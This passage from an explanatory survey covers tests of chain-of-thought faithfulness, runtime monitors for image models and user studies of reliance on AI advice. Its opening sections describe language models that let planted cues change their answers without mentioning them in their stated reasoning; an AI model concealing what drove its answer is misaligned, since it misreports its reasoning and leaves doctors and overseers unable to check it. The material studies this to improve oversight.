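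*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the usual scoring. If the cue changes the answer to the one it points to, the reasoning counts as faithful when it mentions the cue and as unfaithful when it doesn't:

faithfulness rate = (answers that switched and mention the cue) / (answers that switched)

If 200 of 1,000 medical answers switch and 60 of those 200 mention the colleague, the rate is 30%. Turpin and colleagues (2023), Chen and colleagues (2025) and others have used many kinds of cue. Some cues give an expert's opinion or hide the answer in computer-readable notes attached to the question. Others are worked examples, placed before the question, in which the correct option is always the same letter or carries a visible mark.

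A cue of this kind is a planted cause, like the tag on an X-ray, but it is sometimes a valid one. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applies the test to clinical questions with five possible answers. The cue names one answer and appears as ordinary clinical context: a colleague's opinion, how common a disease is, a patient's belief or a local practice. A good doctor considers how common a disease is. The model's fault would be to rely on that figure without disclosing it, because the doctor could then not check whether it was right for her patients.

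This design is closer to hospital use than a note that gives away the answer, because real case notes are full of such remarks, but it is harder to score. A second language model reads the reasoning and classifies the cue as having influenced it, as noted but not followed, or as ignored. Under the instructions, a model that reasons from the evidence to the suggested answer without mentioning the cue does not count as influenced. But if the cue had silently influenced the model, the written reasoning would look the same, so only the comparison with the original question can reveal that influence.

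Even that comparison is uncertain, because language models can give different answers to the same question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) used 100 personal stories from an internet forum whose readers had clearly judged the writer to be in the wrong. For each story, it collected one response from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with an added sentence saying that an expert disagreed, and one response without it. Some answers may therefore switch by chance, and asking each question several times would show how often that happens.

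### What counts as mentioning a cue

Published rates also depend on who or what does the scoring. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives its judge a separate rule for each cue. When the cue is a professor's opinion, any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford counts as an acknowledgement. A response that mentions the professor in passing and then gives other reasons for the same answer would therefore count as faithful. The clinical test also checks whether the cue meaningfully influenced the answer, so it could score the same response differently.

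*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison by Young in which three automatic methods scored the same 10,276 cases and produced faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that appeal to a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a hospital compares two models using rates from two different papers, the difference may therefore come from the scoring methods rather than the models.

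Test results also depend on the type of cue. *Lie to Me* also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025, on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Many tests, including the one with forum stories, use only cues that point to a wrong answer. On these puzzles, such a test would have made the model look almost entirely open about its reasons. In a clinic, a model could rely on a doctor's correct opinions for months without mentioning them, and staff would overestimate how well it diagnoses on its own. Newer models may behave differently, and results on logic puzzles may not carry over to medical questions, but a medical test should include helpful cues as well as misleading ones.

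*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue. A short account may leave out one influence and still report other steps that the answer depended on. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but it is less reassuring for a doctor, who needs to know about the influence that could have misled the model.

Other tests examine whether the answer depends on the stated steps. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists several, such as editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes to match, or removing the knowledge used in one step from the model and asking again. The paper's own test finds concepts that are active inside the network both when the model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning, switches them off, and checks whether the direct answer changes. If it does, the answer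 depended on those concepts. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the cue test, or the reverse, because these tests can show that a stated reason matters, while the cue test can show that an important reason is missing.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) plants the shortcut in a language model's training. The researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. A model that copies the hint therefore reaches about 75% accuracy without learning to calculate reliably. Models trained in the standard way levelled off near that figure, so their overall accuracy did not show whether they were calculating or copying. The researchers had to measure separately how often the models followed wrong hints, how accurate they were on those problems, and how often they mentioned the hint.

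They then tried four changes to the training and report that these made the stated reasoning more faithful, but most of the altered models still levelled off near 75%. Being more open about hints did not by itself make the models much better at arithmetic. The safety benefit would come from readers being able to discount an answer they know came from a hint.

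## Trials of explanations as a check on each output

A runtime monitor, a program that checks each output of a model while the model is in use, also discounts doubtful answers. It lets most outputs through and refers the doubtful ones to a person. In a car, where there may be no time to ask anyone, it can trigger a safe reaction such as braking. Some monitors use an explanation of the output to judge whether it is doubtful. Others use an uncertainty estimate, a numerical measure of the model's uncertainty, instead of an explanation.

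### The cost of catching errors

Suppose a factory inspects 10,000 parts with a model that gets 200 of them wrong, and a check flags 95% of the wrong outputs and 8% of the correct ones.

| Model's output | Parts | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Correct | 9,800 | 784 | 9,016 |
| Total | 10,000 | 974 | 9,026 |

Ten errors escape, or 0.1% of all parts, and people review 974 parts, of which about one in five is really an error. (This assumes that the reviewers correct every error they are shown, which people do not always manage.) In general:

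undetected share = error rate × share of errors missed

review share = error rate × share of errors flagged + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs flagged

An undetected share of 0.1% means little without the review share, because any factory can reach zero by flagging every part and going back to inspecting them all by hand.

### Explanations as alarms

One monitor for traffic-sign recognition, which Kuznietsov and colleagues describe in their review of autonomous driving, compares each explanation with the usual one for that sign. Its developers compute a saliency map S for every type of sign in advance. During the drive, the monitor covers parts of the camera image in turn, records how the output changes, and so obtains a map E for the new image. It then measures how far apart the two maps are:

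distance = √ Σ (Eᵢ − Sᵢ)²

In an invented example with four-cell maps, the stored map for a stop sign might be (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). A new image with the map (0.1, 0.35, 0.45, 0.1) is close to it, at a distance of 0.07. If a sticker in one corner dominates the output and the map becomes (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the distance is 0.73, and the car should not rely on the answer.

This kind of alarm detects unusual explanations, which are not always the bad ones. If most melanomas in a training set have surgical ink beside them, the stored map for "melanoma" will include the ink. The monitor would accept an inked mole as a typical melanoma and might raise an alarm over a real melanoma without ink.

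Other monitors in the same review avoid this by checking named features. One verifies a traffic sign by its colour, shape, and number or symbol. Another uses a concept bottleneck model to check whether an object detector's output is plausible. With these monitors, an engineer decides what a stop sign must look like, so a pattern the network learned from its training data does not become the standard.

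For planned manoeuvres, most monitors in the review use decision trees, which score an action such as a lane change before the car carries it out. Engineers can read these trees, but the trees work only from a description of the surroundings. If that description comes from a camera network that has missed a car, the tree will approve a lane change into that car.

In their 2024 review, Wiggerthale and Reich propose training two sufficiently different models and comparing their explanations as well as their outputs. Two networks might both report a scratch on a steel plate, one because of the scratch and the other because of a shadow. Since their outputs agree, only the explanations would reveal that one of them is right by luck. But two sound networks can also produce different heatmaps, since they may use different parts of the same defect, so someone has to decide how much difference is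 acceptable.

Monitors also take computing power from the main system, and Kuznietsov and colleagues call the trade-off between a monitor's performance and the computing power it needs a huge challenge. If the traffic-sign monitor covers 196 patches of each image in turn and the camera delivers 30 images a second, it has to run the network 5,880 times a second. Comparing the outputs of two networks takes only one extra run per image.

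### The predicted path of a car

Liu and Müller (2023) bring in physical plausibility. They examine a neural network that keeps a car in its lane, and Wiggerthale and Reich summarise their check in three steps:

1. Compute a heatmap with layer-wise relevance propagation, to find the parts of the camera image that mattered most.
2. Apply pixel flipping, the deletion test described earlier, to assess whether those features are reliable.
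3. Use a physical model of the car to calculate its path over the next moments, and show the path to a person.

An invented case shows what the third step can reveal. A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road, and the network steers it along a curve with a radius R of 400 metres. After t seconds the car has moved sideways by roughly

offset = v²t² / 2R

which is half a metre after one second and two metres after two. With 0.85 metres of room on each side, the car leaves its lane after about 1.3 seconds. Nobody can study a predicted path in that time, so a person could use this step to judge recorded drives but hardly to intervene in a live one.

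Liu and Müller hold that a plausible path corresponds to a good decision. This is reasonable for lane keeping alone, but a car can stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian whom the network failed to detect. The third step also works without the other two, because it tests where the car would go, regardless of the reason. So if the whole procedure caught a dangerous decision, it would be unclear whether the heatmap had helped.

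### Uncertainty estimates

Monte Carlo dropout is a common way to estimate uncertainty. The developer runs the network several times on the same image and switches off a different random set of neurons each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

Suppose five runs put the probability that a plate is scratched at 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89. The average is 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the missing neurons barely change the network's output. For another plate, the runs give 0.95, 0.40, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.70. The average is 0.64 and the standard deviation 0.25, so an operator should look at this plate herself.

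The method suits existing networks because a developer can add it after training. An ensemble, which compares several separately trained networks, takes more computation to train and run. Newer methods such as evidential deep learning avoid the repeated runs but require the network to be trained differently. All of these methods can fail when the network has thoroughly learned a shortcut, because the runs may then agree on the same wrong answer.

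A pedestrian detector by Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) joins explanation and uncertainty in one number. Wiggerthale and Reich report that its design follows DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, which requires developers to break high-level requirements down into low-level ones. The high-level requirement here is an orderly internal representation, in which images of pedestrians lie close to learned prototypes. The individual layers of the network have to meet requirements of their own. The detector then measures how far a new image lies from the pedestrian prototypes:

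distance = the smallest ‖z − pₖ‖ over all pedestrian prototypes pₖ

where z is the network's internal summary of the image. A short distance means that the image resembles pedestrians the network knows. A long one is harder to interpret. A road worker in reflective strips might lie far from every prototype, which would be a useful warning that the scene is unfamiliar. But the network might also place her close to ordinary background, and then the long distance looks just like the correct result for an empty road.

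### The R4VR framework

Wiggerthale and Reich's R4VR scheme consists of reliability, validation and verification. The developer takes these steps in that order and the user then takes them in reverse, so the initials run R, four Vs, R. The user starts with verification because an output outside the approved range is not worth examining further. During validation, both the expert in the developer's trial and the later user see an uncertainty estimate as well as an explanation. In the 2024 version, an expert who overrules the model also records why, so that retraining can use the reason as well as the expert's answer.

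The 2024 version left every final decision to a person. Wiggerthale and Reich (2025), in *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework*, call this impractical where a factory must examine thousands of images a day. Their guidelines still require a doctor to review every medical image, but in a factory, people review only the images that trigger a warning and a sample of the rest taken at regular intervals, such as once per shift.

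### Trial on steel surfaces

Wiggerthale and Reich tested the guidelines on a public collection of 18,074 greyscale photographs of steel from production, released for a competition in 2019. Of these, 12,568 are labelled as showing one of four kinds of defect or none.

The first simulation was of a factory that has no labelled images yet. A network trained on a few images suggests labels for new ones, a person corrects the wrong suggestions, and the network learns from the checked labels. If people started with 75 images and retrained the network after every 50, they would have had to label about 460 by hand to collect 975 labelled images, 195 for each of the five classes. The images were in fact already labelled, so the simulation assumed that a person would notice every wrong suggestion.

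For the inspection, the researchers trained two common image networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They initially trained each on a different random half of the training images so that the two would make different mistakes. Across ten repetitions, ResNet18 averaged about 85% accuracy and EfficientNet-B0 about 88%. The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty and Grad-CAM to produce the heatmaps.

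The threshold for "too uncertain" was the upper fence of a box plot, which is the third quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. For example, if the middle half of the correct predictions had uncertainties between 0.01 and 0.05, the fence would be at 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.11. Wrong predictions mostly had higher uncertainties than correct ones, but the two groups overlapped, especially for ResNet18, and some wrong predictions fell below the threshold.

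The researchers then applied both networks to the test images and flagged every image on which the networks disagreed or at least one was too uncertain. This produced 2,921 warnings on 1,665 images. The reported percentages imply a test set of very roughly 6,700 images, so about a quarter would have gone to a person. The researchers also looked at the heatmaps of all the remaining images and picked out 67 more in which the networks had not focused on the defect.

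Many of the flagged images were too bright, too dark or unevenly lit. The researchers found unusual exposure in about 34% of them, compared with 2.4% of the other images. They retrained the networks on artificially altered images and difficult cases, which raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0 to about 97% and of ResNet18 to about 98%. They then set limits on brightness and uncertainty for each class, and a person has to check the output when either value falls outside its limits.

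In the final test the combined accuracy was about 96%, and six wrong outputs triggered no warning. These six are the basis for the claim that fewer than 0.1% of images are both misclassified and undetected. Four of them concerned sound steel, and the other two were defective parts that passed, about 0.03% of the total. If the test set had about 6,700 images, roughly 270 outputs were wrong and about 98% of those triggered a warning.

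### What the heatmaps added in the steel trial

Those warnings were based on uncertainty, brightness and disagreement between the networks, not on explanations. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* credits the result to "uncertainty- and explanation-based warning mechanisms", but the system that left six errors undetected would have raised the same warnings with Grad-CAM switched off.

Explanations may still have helped during development. Their clearest contribution is the 67 extra images, though the researchers do not report how many of these the networks had got wrong. To find them, someone had to look at around 5,000 images and check whether the heatmap covered the defect. A person who does this has already found the defect and could compare it with the network's answer without using the heatmap. The check also does not work on steel without a defect, because the heatmap then has no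 correct location.

The lighting problem seems to have been found by looking at the photographs themselves. In the published example of an image that made both networks uncertain, the heatmaps highlight no particular region, which suggests that something is wrong but not what.

Wiggerthale and Reich also used saliency to choose which pixels of each image to show ResNet18, starting with the most relevant and gradually adding more. The uncertainty was about 0.05 with about 5% of the pixels, rose to 0.28 at 25%, and then fell back to 0.05. They regard this as the behaviour of a reliable model, which is certain at first that it cannot identify the image. But it could also be a weakness, because the network's uncertainty was as low with about 5% of the pixels as with the full image. If a smear of oil hid most of a plate, the uncertainty might be too low to trigger an alarm.

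Having two different networks could account for much of the result. If one is wrong on 3% of images and the other on 2%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06% of images. That is four in 6,700, close to the six errors that went undetected. The errors are probably not independent, because a badly lit image is hard for both networks, but the calculation shows that the heatmaps may have added little. To measure what the heatmaps add, researchers would have to run the same inspection with and without them, refer the same number of images to people in both cases, and count the remaining errors.

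Two other points weaken the 0.1% claim. The researchers ran the final test on the same images they had used to find and address the lighting problem, so a fresh batch of steel would probably produce more undetected errors. They also don't report what share of images the finished system sends to people for review. If it still sent a quarter of them, a factory would save far less labour than the accuracy of 97% or 98% suggests.

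Wiggerthale and Reich did not consider the task critical either. They decided that the risks of steel inspection did not justify involving a domain expert, so the developer carried out the validation. Their motivating example is a train's wheel bearing, where a missed defect could cause a derailment, but nobody has yet tried the guidelines on that task. Nobody has used the system on a production line either, and the researchers leave its speed and its acceptance by operators to future work.

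### Objections from the peer reviewers

The journal published the two reviewers' reports with Wiggerthale and Reich's replies. The original manuscript used a different, smaller set of steel images. One reviewer found these too clean to represent a factory, and noted that the manuscript discussed lighting problems at length although the lighting hardly varied between images. The reviewer also asked how the researchers knew that lighting was the cause, and what evidence supported the words "highly reliable".

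The other reviewer objected to the weak statistics, the outdated networks, the lack of a production test and the lack of any measure of the heatmaps' quality. This reviewer also wanted a comparison with other explanation methods, such as SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. Neither reviewer asked for a comparison with no explanations, the one that would have tested the framework's main idea.

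Wiggerthale and Reich replaced the dataset and the whole experiment within 17 days of submission. They added the comparison of exposure in flagged and unflagged images, acknowledged other possible causes, and listed the lack of a production test as a limitation. They also changed "reliable" to "safe", which is if anything the larger claim, since safety depends on the operators and the production line as well as the model. Both reviewers then accepted the article, each in a sentence or two.

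### ThirdEye and failures in simulated driving

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, uses the explanation itself to trigger the alarm. It computes attention maps, which are heatmaps of what a driving network relies on, and turns each one into a confidence score, so nobody has to look at the maps. The method treats an uncommon map as a sign of conditions the network was not prepared for.

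The researchers tested ThirdEye in a simulator, where they provoked failures with bad weather, poor light and mutation testing, in which a tester deliberately introduces faults into the software. ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures, up to three seconds ahead, and did better than a leading failure predictor for autonomous vehicles. At 50 km/h a car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a warning that early would leave time to brake.

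This is stronger evidence for an explanation-based alarm than the steel trial, because the score depends on the map. But the researchers caused the failures themselves in a simulator, and real roads produce others. A detection rate also has to be weighed against false alarms. A monitor that checks the road once a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal moments would raise 36 false alarms an hour, and passengers would soon want it switched off.

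ThirdEye's lead over one rival also does not show how it compares with the simplest alternatives, such as Monte Carlo dropout or a second network. An unfamiliar image can both produce an unusual attention map and make the runs of a dropout test disagree. In that case, the map adds computing time but few new warnings.

### When a second check is worth adding

An explanation adds to an uncertainty estimate only if it catches errors that the estimate misses. In the factory example with 200 errors, a single check that misses 20% of them lets 40 through. If a second check also misses 20% and the two fail independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors, so only 8 get through. If the two checks always miss the same errors, 40 still get through.

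Heatmaps and dropout estimates from the same network probably fall somewhere in between. The steel trial hints at this, since the heatmaps lost their focus on an image that the uncertainty estimate had already flagged. If a network has learned a shortcut, both checks could miss the error, because the output could be confident and the heatmap could look normal for its class. A check that uses other information, such as a distance sensor or a physical model of the car, is more likely to fail on different cases.

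Independence also means more parts to review. If each check wrongly flags 8% of the 9,800 correct outputs, and these false alarms are independent too, the factory has to review about 1,505 sound parts instead of 784. Including the errors caught, total reviews rise from 944 to 1,697. The factory catches 32 more errors, with about 24 extra reviews for each.

A developer who already has an uncertainty check can therefore test an explanation-based alarm on the outputs that the check let through. In the first example, it let through 10 errors and 9,016 correct outputs. An alarm that caught five of the errors and flagged 2% of the correct outputs would require 185 reviews, or 37 per error caught. That would be worth the inspectors' time for a wheel bearing, but probably not for a cosmetic scratch.

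## Experiments with the people who decide

An alarm that refers a doubtful output to a person prevents harm only if that person decides correctly. To test whether explanations help people do this, researchers give them cases with known answers and count their mistakes. The most informative experiments compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one.

Comparing explained advice with no advice doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment that measured the effects of advice and explanation separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the final gain of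 0.8 percentage points was not statistically significant.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose people choose between two options in 100 cases, and the model's advice is right in 80. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
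|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 78 | 80 |
| Underreliance | 15% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 80% |

In this example, the explanation makes people more accurate but worse at catching the model's errors. The 80 correct decisions are no more than the model would have made alone. If most of the wrong advice classifies melanomas as harmless, the six extra errors of overreliance could do more harm than the eight avoided errors of underreliance would have done.

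The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. If that share is p, an explanation raises accuracy only if

p × (fall in underreliance) > (1 − p) × (rise in overreliance)

Here the explanation reduces underreliance by 10 percentage points and increases overreliance by 30, so it improves decisions only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. If a hospital replaced its scanner and the model's accuracy fell to 60%, staff who followed its advice at the same rates as before would make 71 correct decisions out of 100 with the advice alone and 65 with the explanation.

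An experiment can measure overreliance only if some of the advice is wrong, but some experiments include only correct advice. In those, an explanation that persuaded everyone to accept all the advice would get a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

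### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each received up to nine vignettes (written case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to have caused the respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

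The clinicians diagnosed two patients without a model and six with one. For three of the six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone. The biased models' heatmaps showed the fault by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

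Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps may help somewhat, but the interval excludes a full recovery of the 11.3 points lost, which a hospital would need if it relied on heatmaps as its safeguard. The gain of 1.5 points with the standard model is also small, and the two intervals in that row overlap heavily.

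A heatmap over the bones did not deter clinicians from diagnosing pneumonia. Jabbour, quoted by the University of Michigan, says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician might see the highlighted bones and still not conclude that the model's stated probability is worthless. She might also suspect the model had found something she had missed.

### Two experiments with chest X-rays

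The form of an explanation can matter as much as its presence. In another experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a prototype explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

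When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were 92.8% accurate and those who saw prototypes were 85.3% accurate. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the boxes did not make physicians noticeably better at catching errors. Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification.

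This experiment does not show whether either type of explanation was better than none, because every physician saw one. Radiologists also drew the boxes and chose the comparison images to imitate a good model, so when the advice was right, the box marked a real finding, which a computed heatmap may fail to do.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides the missing comparison by having radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, some with a model's advice alone and others with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without, was 79.1% with advice alone and 83.8% with explanations added, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). This is the clearest benefit of explanation for medical experts among these experiments.

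Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations did not help them find more of it. If this figure means that they recognised 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which would have dropped from about 32% to 23% of the healthy X-rays. That drop would spare patients unnecessary scans and biopsies.

### Persuasion and checking

An explanation can raise accuracy simply by making people agree more often with a model that is usually right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to rule this out by using models about as accurate as their participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law school admission test questions. People with the model's advice performed better than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not increase this gain.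 They made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

People also seem to pay little attention to whether an explanation matches their own reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians and a model each identified the features of a skin lesion that supported their diagnosis. When the two agreed on the diagnosis, the clinicians' trust was only slightly higher if the model's features overlapped more with theirs (rank correlation 0.087), even though reaching the same diagnosis for different reasons gives a doctor some cause for suspicion.

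One way to reduce overreliance on AI is to make people think before they see its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with advice that simply came with an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a hospital could not expect them to help all its staff equally.

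Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a hard maze might take a minute, but following a path the AI has drawn takes a few seconds and shows whether it runs through a wall. Such explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, but reduced it less when they were difficult to follow. People also checked more carefully when they could earn more for a correct answer.

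This could explain why the results for X-rays differ. If a heatmap points to a possible lesion a few millimetres wide, a radiologist can look there and decide whether the lesion is real. If the heatmap covers half a lung in a patient with suspected pneumonia, she still has to interpret the whole image. None of the X-ray experiments measured how much effort checking took, so this remains a conjecture.

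### What reviews of the experiments found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared the maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a single study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

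The results depended on the task. Saliency maps often helped people judge the model, for instance by detecting a bias, mostly when the model was wrong. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, and then only when the model was right. The same heatmap can therefore help a developer find a shortcut the model has learned without helping a doctor diagnose a patient.

Explanations sometimes did serious harm. Müller cites an experiment in which saliency maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in healthy patients. In another, people with saliency maps agreed more often with a model's unconfident predictions and less often with its confident ones, the reverse of what they should have done.

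The quality of the saliency map usually made little difference to people's performance. In one experiment, people estimated ages from faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. In others, people with saliency maps outperformed the model alone, but so did people with deliberately uninformative maps, which resembles a placebo effect.

A medical experiment can test whether the content of an explanation persuades clinicians by falsifying the explanation while keeping the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. Clinicians chose an insulin dose without help, then with a model's suggested dose, and finally with both the suggested dose and a list of reasons. For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the reasons so that each patient feature had the wrong contribution. If clinicians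 become equally confident with true and shuffled reasons, the content of the explanation cannot be what convinced them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Neither giving people an explanation nor showing them the model's confidence made a significant difference.

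What mattered more was who was better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to overrule the model. In the hotel task, people did little better than guessing, so they often overruled advice that was right. The same pattern held across the whole collection. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

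Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to spend less effort on explanations. This is reasonable advice for raising average accuracy, but average accuracy can hide a change in overreliance. In the two-option example, accuracy changes by two points and overreliance by 30, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would show almost no effect. The results also vary widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether explanations help with only some kinds of AI.

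### Explanations written by language models

Most of the experiments in these reviews used heatmaps, highlighted words or similar explanations, but language models can give their reasons in ordinary medical prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how the format of such reasons affects radiologists. According to HealthManagement.org's summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists made the best diagnoses and better judged when to rely on the model when it set out its reasoning step by step. A differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

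Differential diagnoses did not work best, even though doctors use them every day, possibly because a list gives a doctor little to check. If a model writes that fluid is visible at the base of the left lung and gives heart failure as the diagnosis, the radiologist can look for the fluid, but if it only lists heart failure above pneumonia, she has to work out the reasons herself. This explanation would fit the maze experiments, though a step-by-step account can also be persuasive when it is wrong or leaves out what influenced the answer.

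Persuasive text is a particular concern when the model is unreliable. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of medical diagnosis with conversational AI, notes that people quickly lose trust in an automated system after it makes mistakes, and that good explanations may partly make up for this loss. That effect could be dangerous for patients, because a doctor who has seen a model fail has good reason to check its next answer.

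Different explanations can also expose different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used three types of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type let them check individual lesions but not the logic connecting the lesions to the stage. Another followed clinical reasoning, and they trusted it most, but it took more mental effort. The most abstract type often undermined trust. These findings come from interviews about the radiologists' impressions rather than counts of errors caught, but they suggest that before choosing a type of explanation, a hospital should decide which errors its staff most need to notice.

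### The case against explaining single clinical decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what in that part mattered. If part of the left lung lights up in a suspected case of pneumonia, the doctor has to guess which feature there influenced the output, and she will probably assume it was the one she would have looked for.

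The explanation is also the output of a second calculation, which can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Nobody can tell the doctor how likely it is to be wrong for this patient, so she has two uncertain outputs to judge instead of one. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider explanations useful for checking how a model behaves across many patients, where developers can look for patterns and test them. To protect individual patients, they recommend thoroughly validating the model on data from the hospital that developed it and from elsewhere, and they warn against requiring explanations.

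A heatmap could support a single decision if it looked clearly different when the model was wrong. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva et al., 2024) measured how well people can see such a difference. Its 139 participants, many with a university background, looked at everyday photographs. Each photograph came with its correct label and either a heatmap or the model's confidence scores. Without seeing the model's answer, the participants had to say whether it had classified the photograph correctly. The model was right half the time, so guessing would give 50%.

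Participants were right about whether to accept an output 60% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best of the five heatmap methods, and 70% of the time with confidence scores. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 78% of the correct outputs and, judging from their overall score, about 58% of the wrong ones. With SHAP, they rejected most outputs, both correct and wrong, accepting 34% of the correct ones and 22% of the wrong ones.

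If doctors judged outputs as these participants did, and the model was right for 80% of patients, an output they accepted after seeing its Grad-CAM heatmap would have an 84% chance of being right. That is only 4 percentage points above the model's overall accuracy. With confidence scores, the chance would be 89%. Doctors reading X-rays may do better or worse than the participants, but the calculation illustrates the objection of Ghassemi and colleagues.

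One reply is that an explanation can be useful without justifying anything. The radiologists who looked for lung lesions did better with explanations than without them, perhaps because a highlighted area prompted them to look again and decide from the X-ray itself. If so, the visible lesion was the evidence for the diagnosis, and the explanation only helped them find it. This reply is convincing for small, visible findings, but it doesn't help when the doctor can't check the model's conclusion herself, as when it predicts from an X-ray who will die within a year.

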